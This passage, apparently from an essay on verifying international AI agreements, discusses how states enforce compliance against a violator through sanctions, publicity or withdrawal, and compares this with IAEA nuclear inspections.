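Neither arrangement can make a violator accept a better inspector. The honest government would have to use whatever leverage it had outside the system, such as sanctions, publicity or a threat to leave the agreement. Nuclear inspections work similarly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether states are complying, then refers apparent breaches to other states for enforcement.
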